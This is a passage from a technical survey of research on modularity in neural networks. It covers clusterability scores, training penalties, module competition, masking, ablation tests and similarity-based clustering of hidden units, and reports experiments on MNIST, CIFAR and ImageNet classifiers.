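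The n-cut avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the number of groups. But Amer and Maul point out that an algorithm of this kind returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the graph has no such structure. Filan and colleagues repeated their experiments on pruned networks using 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups. The results for 4, 7 and 10 groups resembled those for 12, but with 2 groups no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

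The network's layers may explain this exception. The easiest way to divide a layered network in two may be to separate the early layers from the late ones. Only the weights between two adjacent layers then cross the boundary. Shuffling within layers does not change the total of these weights, so the trained network and its shuffled copies would get the same score. Their average scores were almost equal, for example 0.333 and 0.330 on MNIST without dropout. When the network is divided into more groups, some of them may also reflect its layout rather than what it has learned.

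### Training for clusterability

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable. Their first method adds eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the loss. In the four-unit example, the second eigenvalue and the n-cut of the best division into two groups are both 0.4. They are not always equal, but a low second eigenvalue guarantees that a graph is easy to divide into two groups, and a low $k$th eigenvalue does the same for $k$ groups. The training program can calculate how each weight affects these eigenvalues and adjust the weights to lower them.

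A network could reduce this penalty without becoming more modular. As with the Hessian, rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change the score but not the network's outputs. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled each hidden unit's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every training step.

They tested the penalty by training ten small networks with it and ten without it on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 units.

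| Training | n-cut | Shuffled | Beat all 50 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, which is true without pruning. But it made the unpruned networks more clusterable only in absolute terms, and their shuffled copies were on average even more clusterable. With pruning, the penalty increased clusterability both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

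Their other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplies weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. These factors keep the average size of the weights the same. On MNIST, the pruned networks reached an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary pruned networks, and their accuracy was practically unchanged at 98.3%. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks. Because the tags are random, the low n-cut mainly indicates that a network can be trained with groups imposed at the start, not that training found useful ones.

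Other researchers have returned to discouraging long connections. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) places units in space, penalises each connection in proportion to its length and sometimes swaps units to shorten connections further. Without such a layout, swapping two units in a layer along with their weights changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties, so training does not favour keeping related units together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, and adds ways to extract the resulting modules.

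Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler penalty. They divide the units on each side of a weight table into the same number of groups before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside matching groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in matching groups}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ equal groups, random weights give a $C$ of about $1/k$. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, spectral clustering into four groups gave a $C$ of 0.24, no better than chance. After two rounds of further training with the penalty, $C$ was 0.97. Since the penalty can produce groups almost anywhere, Golechha and colleagues used blocks of neighbouring units.

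They then took a network that classified small photographs and removed every connection not needed to recognise a given class. Without the penalty, the remaining part had on average 61% more parameters. But the groups were no more specialised in particular tasks than arbitrary blocks in ordinary networks. In a larger language model trained on chemistry questions, the penalty also reduced performance.

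### Competition between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy and does not lead modules to develop meaningful roles. They propose making modules compete for inputs instead of constraining the weights. Their method divides a hidden layer into, say, four modules and measures how strongly each responds to an image. It keeps the module with the strongest response active and sets the activations of the others to zero. For that image, the classification loss therefore changes only the winning module's weights in that layer.

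Left to itself, this process can collapse. A module that responds slightly more strongly than the others gets more images, learns more from them and may end up winning every time. Rossigneux and Haroun prevent this by adding a term to the loss. The responses to image $x$ become a list of probabilities $q(x)$, one for each module, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big(\overline{H(q(x))} - H(\bar q)\Big)$$

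$H$ is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when all modules have equal probability. The bars denote averages over a batch of images. The first term in the brackets therefore favours concentrating the probability for each image on one module, and the second favours equal use of the modules over many images. Neither term uses the image labels, although the labels still influence the modules through the classification loss. A further refinement makes modules compete for units, so that one can grow only if others shrink.

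They compared this method with ordinary training and with the penalty of Golechha and colleagues, using a small convolutional network with fully connected layers at the end. They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the module that responds most strongly to the image. This is zero if the class does not help to predict the module. With four modules, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when each class always activates the same module and the modules share the images equally.

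| Training | ImageNet-100: accuracy | ImageNet-100: information | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Both datasets contain photographs from 100 classes. Competition produces modules that respond to different classes. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. This specialization is useful only if the modules compete during training. When all of them stayed active during training, they still came to respond most strongly to different classes, but the module that responded most strongly to an image's class often could not classify the image by itself.

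The results give little support to the claim that clusterability damages accuracy. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100, nearly the same as competition did, and did not lower it on CIFAR-100. On two other selections of 100 ImageNet classes, networks trained with the penalty were on average as accurate as those trained ordinarily.

The claim about specialization also needs qualifying. For the second and third fully connected layers, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then ablated each module and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

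| Training | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Most classes assigned to one module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 39 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 45 |
| Clusterability penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 69 |
| Clusterability penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 86 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 28 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 28 |

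Modules trained with the clusterability penalty mattered more for their own classes than for other classes. In the second layer, this difference was twice as large as for modules trained with competition. Their weakness is that one module handles most of the classes, which also keeps the mutual information low. Even arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network showed a difference, so this test alone does not establish that a network has distinct modules.

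Differences in setting explain part of the disagreement with Filan and colleagues. Rossigneux and Haroun did not test the eigenvalue penalty or the clusterable starting weights, and they used harder images and a different type of network. The drop in accuracy also varies within each study, from zero to almost four points, and was largest when Filan and colleagues combined their penalty with pruning. Telling how much of the variation comes from the method and how much from the task would require testing all the methods on the same networks.

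On specialization, the two papers measured different things. Filan and colleagues scored only the weights, and took their results only as reason to hope that the networks were modular in some other sense. Filan writes in his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), that modularity needs some functional relevance to help people understand networks.

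## From 2020: Testing whether connected groups do separate jobs

A group of closely connected units may not do a separate job, and researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether it does. Some researchers choose a job and search for the weights that perform it. Others use clustering to find a group, then measure what the network loses without it. Béna and Goodman built a network with two predefined groups and controlled how many connections joined them.

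### Masks that isolate a function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object to clustering units because a unit can simply pass signals along. Two functions may use the same unit but reach it through different weights. Csordás et al. therefore look for modules among the weights. For a chosen function, such as addition, they search for a mask, which specifies the weights to keep and sets the rest to zero.

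The weights themselves stay frozen during the search. Each weight $w_i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which determines the probability of keeping it:

$$w_i' = b_i\,w_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps the weight and 0 if it does not. The probabilities all start at 90%. At each step, the program draws several random masks, runs the network on examples of the chosen function only, and adjusts the numbers $l_i$ to lower

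$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every $l_i$ down, so a weight is kept only if removing it makes the answers worse. An on-off switch has no useful derivative, so the program calculates derivatives as if each switch could move smoothly between on and off. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

Csordás and colleagues let a mask only keep or remove each weight, because a mask that could also rescale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. But Béna and Goodman, who also used masks, point out that even a mask that only removes weights can make a network with random, untrained weights perform well. They checked that their own masks worked substantially better on trained networks. A mask therefore identifies weights that are sufficient for a function, but the complete network may rely on others. One way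 to check is to invert the mask, removing exactly the weights it kept, and test what the network can still do.

### Different functions and repeated functions

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse weights when they perform the same function twice.

For the first test, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and least in the hidden layers, so the networks showed some tendency to separate the two functions. But the size of the overlap is hard to interpret, because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication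 used 380, including all of those 100, the shared weights would be only 26% of the total. They therefore also calculated the overlap as a share of the smaller mask.

With only the weights for one operation in place, an ordinary layered network tended to perform that operation whichever one the input specified. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, tended to give invalid answers. The two operations were apparently harder to separate in the LSTM.

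In the second test, a network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$. Each sum had its own input and output units, but the network could have used the same hidden weights for both. The layered network cannot use the same units for both sums at once, so the researchers gave it the two pairs one after the other to make sharing possible. The table gives the percentage of correct sums, compared with 1% for guessing.

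| Weights left in the network | Layered: $a+b$ | Layered: $c+d$ | LSTM: $a+b$ | LSTM: $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for $c+d$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same job, because the networks had learned addition twice. Such a result can show that two processes use separate parts without showing that the parts do anything different. Removing the mask for $a+b$ removes weights that connect $a$ and $b$ to the rest of the network, so that sum would fail even if the hidden layers were shared. Its failure is therefore unsurprising, and the informative result is that the networks still compute the other sum.

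Whether a network with two separate adders is less modular than one with a shared adder depends on the definition. Lipson warned that reuse ties parts of a system together, so by that standard separate adders are more modular. Csordás and colleagues value reuse because a shared adder learns from all the examples and can handle any numbers from either source.

The researchers found the same tendency not to reuse weights in a network that learned a series of digit-recognition tasks. Each task used the MNIST images with the pixels rearranged in a new order. A new first layer could undo the rearrangement and let existing weights do the rest, so the researchers retrained that layer for each task and froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used. The network still mostly used fresh weights until it ran out of them. It did share many weights in its later layers when the starting probabilities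 were higher for old weights than for unused ones (0.88 against 0.27), so sharing was possible even though ordinary training did not produce it.

Csordás and colleagues propose that this happens because a standard network has no separate means of moving information. The same weights must carry a signal to the right place and transform it, so it is hard to deliver two signals to one adder in the same format. In their experiments, weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether the tasks shared inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same function.

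### Rules, patterns and classes

If a network does not reuse its parts, it may also fail to apply a rule to new cases. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. They trained networks on commands of every kind, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If a network had learned a general rule for "twice", the weights that handle "walk twice" should also handle "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the "jump" combinations missing from the restricted set. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the move "jump".

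Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns specific to certain combinations instead of reusable rules. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems and tested on hard ones gave similar results. The conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the search for a mask rewards removing weights. The search may therefore discard part of a general rule and keep a shortcut that works on the restricted set.

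In their last experiment, they looked for weights that serve a single class in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained one mask on all the classes and ten others, each with a different class left out, keeping the same output-layer weights in every mask. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. So at least some weights in the earlier layers serve mainly one class, but they do not necessarily form a connected group.

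### Importance and coherence

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) started from the groups instead. They divided image classifiers by spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues had used to find a low n-cut. They built the graph's edges either from the weights or from squared correlations between the units' activities. With squared correlations, two units counted as close if they always rose together or if one always rose when the other fell. They used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, then split each cluster by layer.

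They reasoned that a group with a necessary job of its own should be important, meaning that removing it harms the network, and coherent, meaning that its units respond to related things. They measured importance as the loss of accuracy after ablating the group. One measure of coherence was how unevenly that loss fell on the classes, calculated as the largest loss for any class minus the smallest. Another used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites chosen units as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group, the group's units probably detect related features.

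Each group competed against 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The Fisher statistic summarises the resulting ranks:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, and $p_i$ is 0.025 for a group that beats all 19 rivals and 0.975 for one that loses to all of them. Random groups would score 0.98 on average. A group that ranks first adds 3.7 to the sum and one that ranks last adds only 0.03, so a few excellent groups can outweigh many poor ones.

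To describe a typical group, Hod and colleagues therefore calculated a second number, the effect measure. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the group's result and $\mu$ is the mean for the random groups it is compared with. A value of 1 means no difference, and a group that scores 50% above that mean gets 1.2. The table shows both numbers for groups based on the weights of the whole network, with the Fisher statistic first.

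| Network | Loss of accuracy | Unevenness across classes | Response to best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13; 1.12 | 0.91; 0.70 | 1.32; 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29; 0.84 | 0.84; 0.53 | 1.10; 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50; 0.68 | 2.12; 0.41 | 1.46; 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54; 1.21 | 0.49; 0.79 | 1.72; 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not reported | not reported | 1.91; 1.06 |
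| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42; 0.93 | 1.13; 0.96 | not reported |

Clustering produced a larger number of highly important groups than chance would, but the typical group was often less important than a random one. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50, but the effect measure was only 0.68.

The test mostly found no evidence that clusters specialize in particular classes. Removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random units did, even in VGG-16, where the clusters were more important than random groups. This is compatible with the class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found, because those weights may be scattered over many clusters.

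Feature visualization gave better but modest results. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, a single image could typically excite a cluster about 10 to 20% more strongly than a random group. For the CIFAR-10 network, the advantage was about 100% when the clusters came from correlations, but this result is partly circular because units that vary together are easy to excite together. Clusters based on that network's weights showed no such advantage on average.

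Hod and colleagues also clustered networks that had to add two digits placed side by side in one image. Nearly all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, more so than random groups. Filan and colleagues had not checked this when they scored the wiring of networks trained on a similar task. The first layer is an easy case, though, because the weights into a first-layer unit directly determine which pixels affect it.

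A coherent group might also consist of near-duplicates that do the same small thing. Hod and colleagues doubt that duplicates fully explain the results, because clustering by correlation should find duplicates more readily than clustering by weights, yet the groups it produced were not reliably more important or coherent. They present their tests as a way to choose groups for closer study, since the tests do not identify what a group does. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) combines these tests with the comparison against shuffled networks. It describes image classifiers as often "highly clusterable and locally specialized", though the earlier results support "often" better than "highly".

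### Two modules and a controlled number of links

In clustered networks, nobody knows in advance what the separate jobs are. Béna and Goodman avoided this by designing both the task and the wiring. Their network has two recurrent modules, and each receives its own handwritten digit. The network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other if not. Each module can therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

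Every unit connects to every unit in its own module, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules exists. With $N$ units per module, there are $2N^2$ connections inside modules and $2pN^2$ between them. The share inside is $1/(1+p)$, and chance would put half of them there, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The score $Q$ runs from 0, when all possible connections exist, to 0.5, when the modules are separate. The first version of the study used 100 units per module, so 1,000 links in each direction gave a $Q$ of 0.41 and 100 links gave 0.49.

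Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. The first was to retrain a module's output weights to name one of the digits and measure the accuracy. Retraining the whole output stage worked very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random, because the activity of 100 units retains so much of the image that the new output weights alone can recognise the digit. The researchers therefore passed the activity through a bottleneck of five units, which can carry the identity of a digit but not much of its image.

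For the second measure, they trained a mask to recognise one digit with 5% of the weights and counted how many of those weights lay in each module. The third measure compared a module's activity across pairs of examples that shared one digit but not the other. If a module processes only its own digit, changing the other should hardly affect its activity.

All three measures rose with $Q$, but mostly at high values. The retraining and correlation measures showed specialization only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, and the mask measure rose substantially only from about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, which is above Newman's usual threshold for a good division, the modules could have almost no specialization.

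The final version replaced the masks with ablation and used modules of 25 units. Béna and Goodman again found only weak specialization at values of $Q$ above 0.4. To calculate specialization, they rescaled each accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect. For example, if chance is 10% and a new output stage identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time, the rescaled accuracies are 0.9 and 0.2, and the module's specialization is the difference, 0.7.

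This measures where information is available, which may not be where the network produces it. Suppose the first module identifies its digit and sends the answer to the second. Both modules then contain the answer, so measured specialization falls, even though only the first identified the digit. A low score therefore shows that the modules do not keep their information separate, but they may still have divided the work. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures also missed another division of work, in which one module made all the decisions and the other supplied context. This often happened when each module had its own output.

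### Environment, resources and timing

The final version varied the conditions to find out when specialization appears. The two digits had to be reasonably independent, because when they were usually the same, one nearly determined the other and the modules did not specialize. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets, since learning to recognize one set helps less with the other.

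Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. The main factor was the number of links between modules when each module saw only its own digit, and the number of units when both modules saw both digits. In the second case, modules began to specialize once each was too small to recognize both digits on its own. A shared output stage and a narrow bottleneck before it also increased specialization.

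Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single example. With many links, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules started to communicate. It then held steady if the images stayed the same, but kept falling if they contained fresh noise at each step, probably because the modules still had something useful to exchange. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. A module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other module's digit, then switched when its own arrived. A module's specialization score can therefore depend on when researchers measure it.

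Béna and Goodman suggest that the groups may have specialized only with so few links between them because the networks were small and the task needed very little communication. But *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* reports a similar difficulty in recurrent networks with two predefined groups. These networks had to remember two independent things, yet individual units responded to a mixture of both unless training also penalised the information that the groups shared.

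### Branches, faces and objects

Some image classifiers contain branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the branches in AlexNet, an influential early classifier whose designers split its first layers in two to train it on two processors. One branch came to detect black-and-white edges and the other colours. The same division appeared when researchers retrained the network, used other designs with two branches, or trained on a different collection of photographs.

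In a later network, InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related units in one layer were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 units. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance below one in 10<sup>20</sup>. They noticed the pattern before they counted, which makes the figure less meaningful, but the probability is far too small for that to explain the pattern. A more serious problem is that this branch also used larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves. However, the branch with the same filter size in the previous layer specialised in colour contrast and contained no curve detectors.

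Voss and colleagues suggest that specialization reinforces itself. Once the early part of a branch detects some edges, the later part can most easily learn features made from edges, which makes more edge detectors useful. The branches may also follow a division that would exist even without them. In the first two layers of an InceptionV1 network, which have no branches, the main pattern in the sizes of the weights separated colour units from black-and-white ones.

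Branches fit Béna and Goodman's results, because branches have no links to each other until they rejoin. But even complete separation does not guarantee that branches do clearly separate jobs. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters distributed between the branches, and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

Functions can also separate without anyone dividing the network. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2022) examined networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages did general visual processing, while the final stages had parts dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said they had built nothing specific to faces into the network.

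In the double-addition experiment, the network used separate weights for the two sums even though both required the same function, apparently because they had separate inputs and outputs. Names of people and names of objects are also separate outputs, so some of the separation near the end of a network may come from this rather than from any special difficulty of faces.

Wiring is most informative about what a group cannot do. A branch cannot use information that never reaches it, and a module in Béna and Goodman's network has no information about the other digit until the first signal arrives. Once signals can pass, the number of links does not reliably indicate what they carry. A thousand links might all carry the same bit about whether a digit is odd, leaving the modules' jobs distinct, while far fewer could carry the digit's full identity. Béna and Goodman draw the same lesson for neuroscience,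 that even a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to show how it divides its work.

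## 2022: A module as a cluster of functionally similar units

When researchers can't tell from a network's wiring how it divides its work, they can look at what the units do. Lange and colleagues did this by asking which units in a layer function alike, which is easier to answer than what a module is. Once every pair of units has a similarity score, standard methods can sort the layer into clusters. A module in this sense is a group of units in one hidden layer that function more like one another than like the rest of the layer.

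They present this as a workable basis for experiments rather than a definitive definition of a module. They leave wiring out of the definition because they think structural modularity is useful only if it supports distinct functions, and distinct functions often have to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps locate it in a cluttered scene, so cutting the links between "what" and "where" processing could do harm.

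In preliminary work, Lange and colleagues compared whole groups of units instead of pairs, looking for groups that were unlike one another. The available measures depend heavily on the number of units in each group, and the researchers saw no obvious way to correct for that. Comparing units in pairs avoids this problem.

### Four measures of similarity

Two units can be alike because inputs drive them in the same way, which is upstream similarity, or because they affect the result in the same way, which is downstream similarity. Lange and colleagues use two measures of each kind. The simplest upstream measure is the covariance of the units' activations:

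$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

Here $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $k$, $\bar h_i$ is its average over all $K$ images, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. The score is high if the two units tend to rise and fall on the same images, and equally high if one tends to rise when the other falls.

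The other upstream measure is input sensitivity, which uses the derivatives of the units with respect to the pixels:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_m}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_m}\right|$$

The inner sum runs over the pixels of image $k$. Two units are alike by this measure if the same small changes to an image affect both. This can differ from covariance. In holiday photographs, for example, a sand detector and a swimsuit detector may respond to the same pictures and so have a high covariance, but their input sensitivity score would be low because they depend on different pixels.

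Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. It compares how the two units affect the network's outputs $y_o$:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The last measure applies Lipson's proposal to activations and uses the Hessian of the loss $L$:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

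By this measure, two units are alike if the effect of one on the loss depends on how active the other is. That sounds more like interaction than similarity, but in these networks it comes close to output sensitivity. As with the weights of a single layer, small changes in a layer's activations change each output in proportion, so all the curvature comes from the loss:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j} = \sum_{o,\,o'}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,C_{oo'}\,\frac{\partial y_{o'}}{\partial h_j}$$

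$C$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If it were the identity matrix, the two downstream measures would be the same. With the usual loss for classifiers, the diagonal entry for a digit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that digit. This is 0.25 if $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.001 if $p$ is 0.999, so the Hessian measure depends mostly on images for which no digit has a probability near 1.

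The same reasoning makes the distinction between functional and structural measures less clear. In the last hidden layer, the derivative of an output with respect to a unit is the weight between them, so output sensitivity there depends on the weights and not on the input images.

Each measure also has a normalized version:

$$\hat S_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}\,S_{jj}}}$$

The normalized score runs from 0 to 1, and for covariance it is the absolute value of the correlation. As with Lipson's Hessian, the division stops the score from depending on the scale of a unit's activations. Lange and colleagues also kept the raw versions of the four measures, for a total of eight, because other researchers had argued that the directions in which activity varies most also matter most for learning.

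### Searching for the best grouping

For each measure, Lange and colleagues treat the similarities between units as the edge weights of a graph, leaving out each unit's similarity to itself. They then search for the grouping with the highest modularity score $Q$, using an approximate two-step method.

The program first splits the units using a spectral method. For every pair of units, it subtracts the share of similarity expected by chance from the actual share, then finds the resulting matrix's eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue. Units with positive entries go into one group and units with negative entries into another. The program keeps the split only if it raises $Q$, and then tries to split each group in the same way.

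The second step corrects mistakes. The program picks a unit at random, calculates what $Q$ would be if the unit moved to each of the other groups or to a new one, and chooses randomly among these options, strongly favoring higher $Q$. If there were only two options, it would take the better one about 97% of the time. The occasional worse move helps the search escape groupings that no single move can improve, and the program saves the best grouping it has found. Leaving out either step usually lowered $Q$ and never raised it.

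The search decides for itself how many clusters to use. Since a cluster of two units hardly matters as much as one of thirty, Lange and colleagues count clusters in a way that takes account of size:

$$\text{number of clusters} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c r_c \ln r_c\Big)$$

where $r_c$ is the fraction of units in cluster $c$. Two clusters of 32 units count as 2, but a cluster of 62 and a cluster of 2 count as only 1.15.

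### One layer with two good groupings

A layer of four units shows why the choice between upstream and downstream matters. Suppose that the network has two inputs, A and B, which vary independently. Units 1 and 2 both copy A, and units 3 and 4 both copy B. Output 1 adds units 1 and 3, and output 2 adds units 2 and 4. If A and B have a variance of 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the two upstream measures give one table of similarities and the two downstream measures give another:

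$$S^{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upstream clusters are {1,2} and {3,4}, and the downstream clusters are {1,3} and {2,4}. In both cases, all the similarity is within clusters, where half would be expected by chance, so $Q$ is 0.5, the highest possible score for two equal clusters. But no two units are in the same cluster both upstream and downstream.

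Ablation would not settle which grouping is right, because both groupings show a double dissociation. Switching off units 1 and 2 removes input A from both outputs and leaves B, while switching off units 3 and 4 does the reverse. Switching off units 1 and 3 eliminates output 1 and leaves output 2 intact, while switching off units 2 and 4 does the reverse. The first grouping passes the test if a unit's function is to carry an input, and the second passes if its function is to produce an output.

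The wiring does not help either, because the two inputs, four units and two outputs form a ring of eight nodes that looks the same from every input and every output. Adding the two tables would be even worse, because the best $Q$ for the combined similarities is zero. Watanabe and colleagues had grouped units by their incoming and outgoing connections together, which Lange and colleagues contrast with their own method.

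### 270 networks and four predictions

Real networks might not have this problem, since training could make units that respond alike also act alike. To find out, Lange and colleagues trained 270 copies of the digit classifier from the first section, which has two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of regularization, the general name for techniques that restrain a network during training.

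| Technique | Settings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty (sum of squared weights) | 9 | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | 7 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Dropout | 14 | 5% to 70% of units |

They discarded 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of test images correctly, all of them trained with extreme settings, and kept 249. For comparison, they analysed 500 untrained networks with random weights. The published version of the study adds networks with two layers of 256 units and networks with five layers of 64 units.

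Before running the experiments, they wrote down four predictions, and all of them turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers $Q$, because it spreads each function over many units | Dropout raised $Q$ more than either penalty |
| The L2 penalty hardly affects $Q$ | It raised $Q$ modestly |
| The L1 penalty raises $Q$ by thinning out links between groups | Its effect was weak and similar to that of L2 |
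| All eight measures broadly agree | Upstream and downstream measures gave different clusters |

The argument behind the L2 prediction does not strictly apply to these networks. It relied on the sum of squared weights staying the same when a network mixes its signals across units, as in the linear example of Qian and colleagues. Here each unit separately sets negative sums to zero, so mixing the signals changes what the network computes. L1 produced about as many near-zero weights as L2, which may explain why their effects were similar. In the wider networks, the L1 penalty began to raise the downstream scores, but a slightly stronger penalty made the networks much less accurate.

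Untrained networks had about as many clusters as trained ones, rarely more than six in a layer of 64 units. Lange and colleagues attribute the number to the MNIST images more than to training. But they used no other images, so the number could also come from the search for the highest $Q$.

### Upstream and downstream clusters disagree

To compare the measures, Lange and colleagues clustered the units in each layer of each network in all eight ways and calculated how well each grouping predicted every other. They compared groupings of the same layer, so any disagreement had to come from the measures. The upstream groupings largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream groupings, but agreement between the two families was low. The wider and deeper networks showed the same pattern.

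A reviewer pointed out that two quite different groupings might both be nearly optimal for the same table of similarities. In that case the disagreement would reflect the search and not the network. Lange and colleagues therefore added a transfer test, which scores the clusters from one measure on the similarities from another, in both directions, and averages the results:

$$\frac{Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)}{2}$$

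$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the best groupings for the similarities $A$ and $B$, respectively. In the four-unit example, the downstream clusters contain none of the upstream similarity, so their transfer score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The test on the trained networks confirmed the overall pattern, so the search is unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

The downstream measures agreed with one another even in untrained networks, probably because both combine the same derivatives. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training, and mainly when regularization was strong. The gap between the upstream and downstream measures existed before training, and training on digits narrowed it only slightly. The main exception was strong L1 regularization, where the upstream clusters agreed moderately with those from the raw downstream measures, but not with those from the normalized ones.

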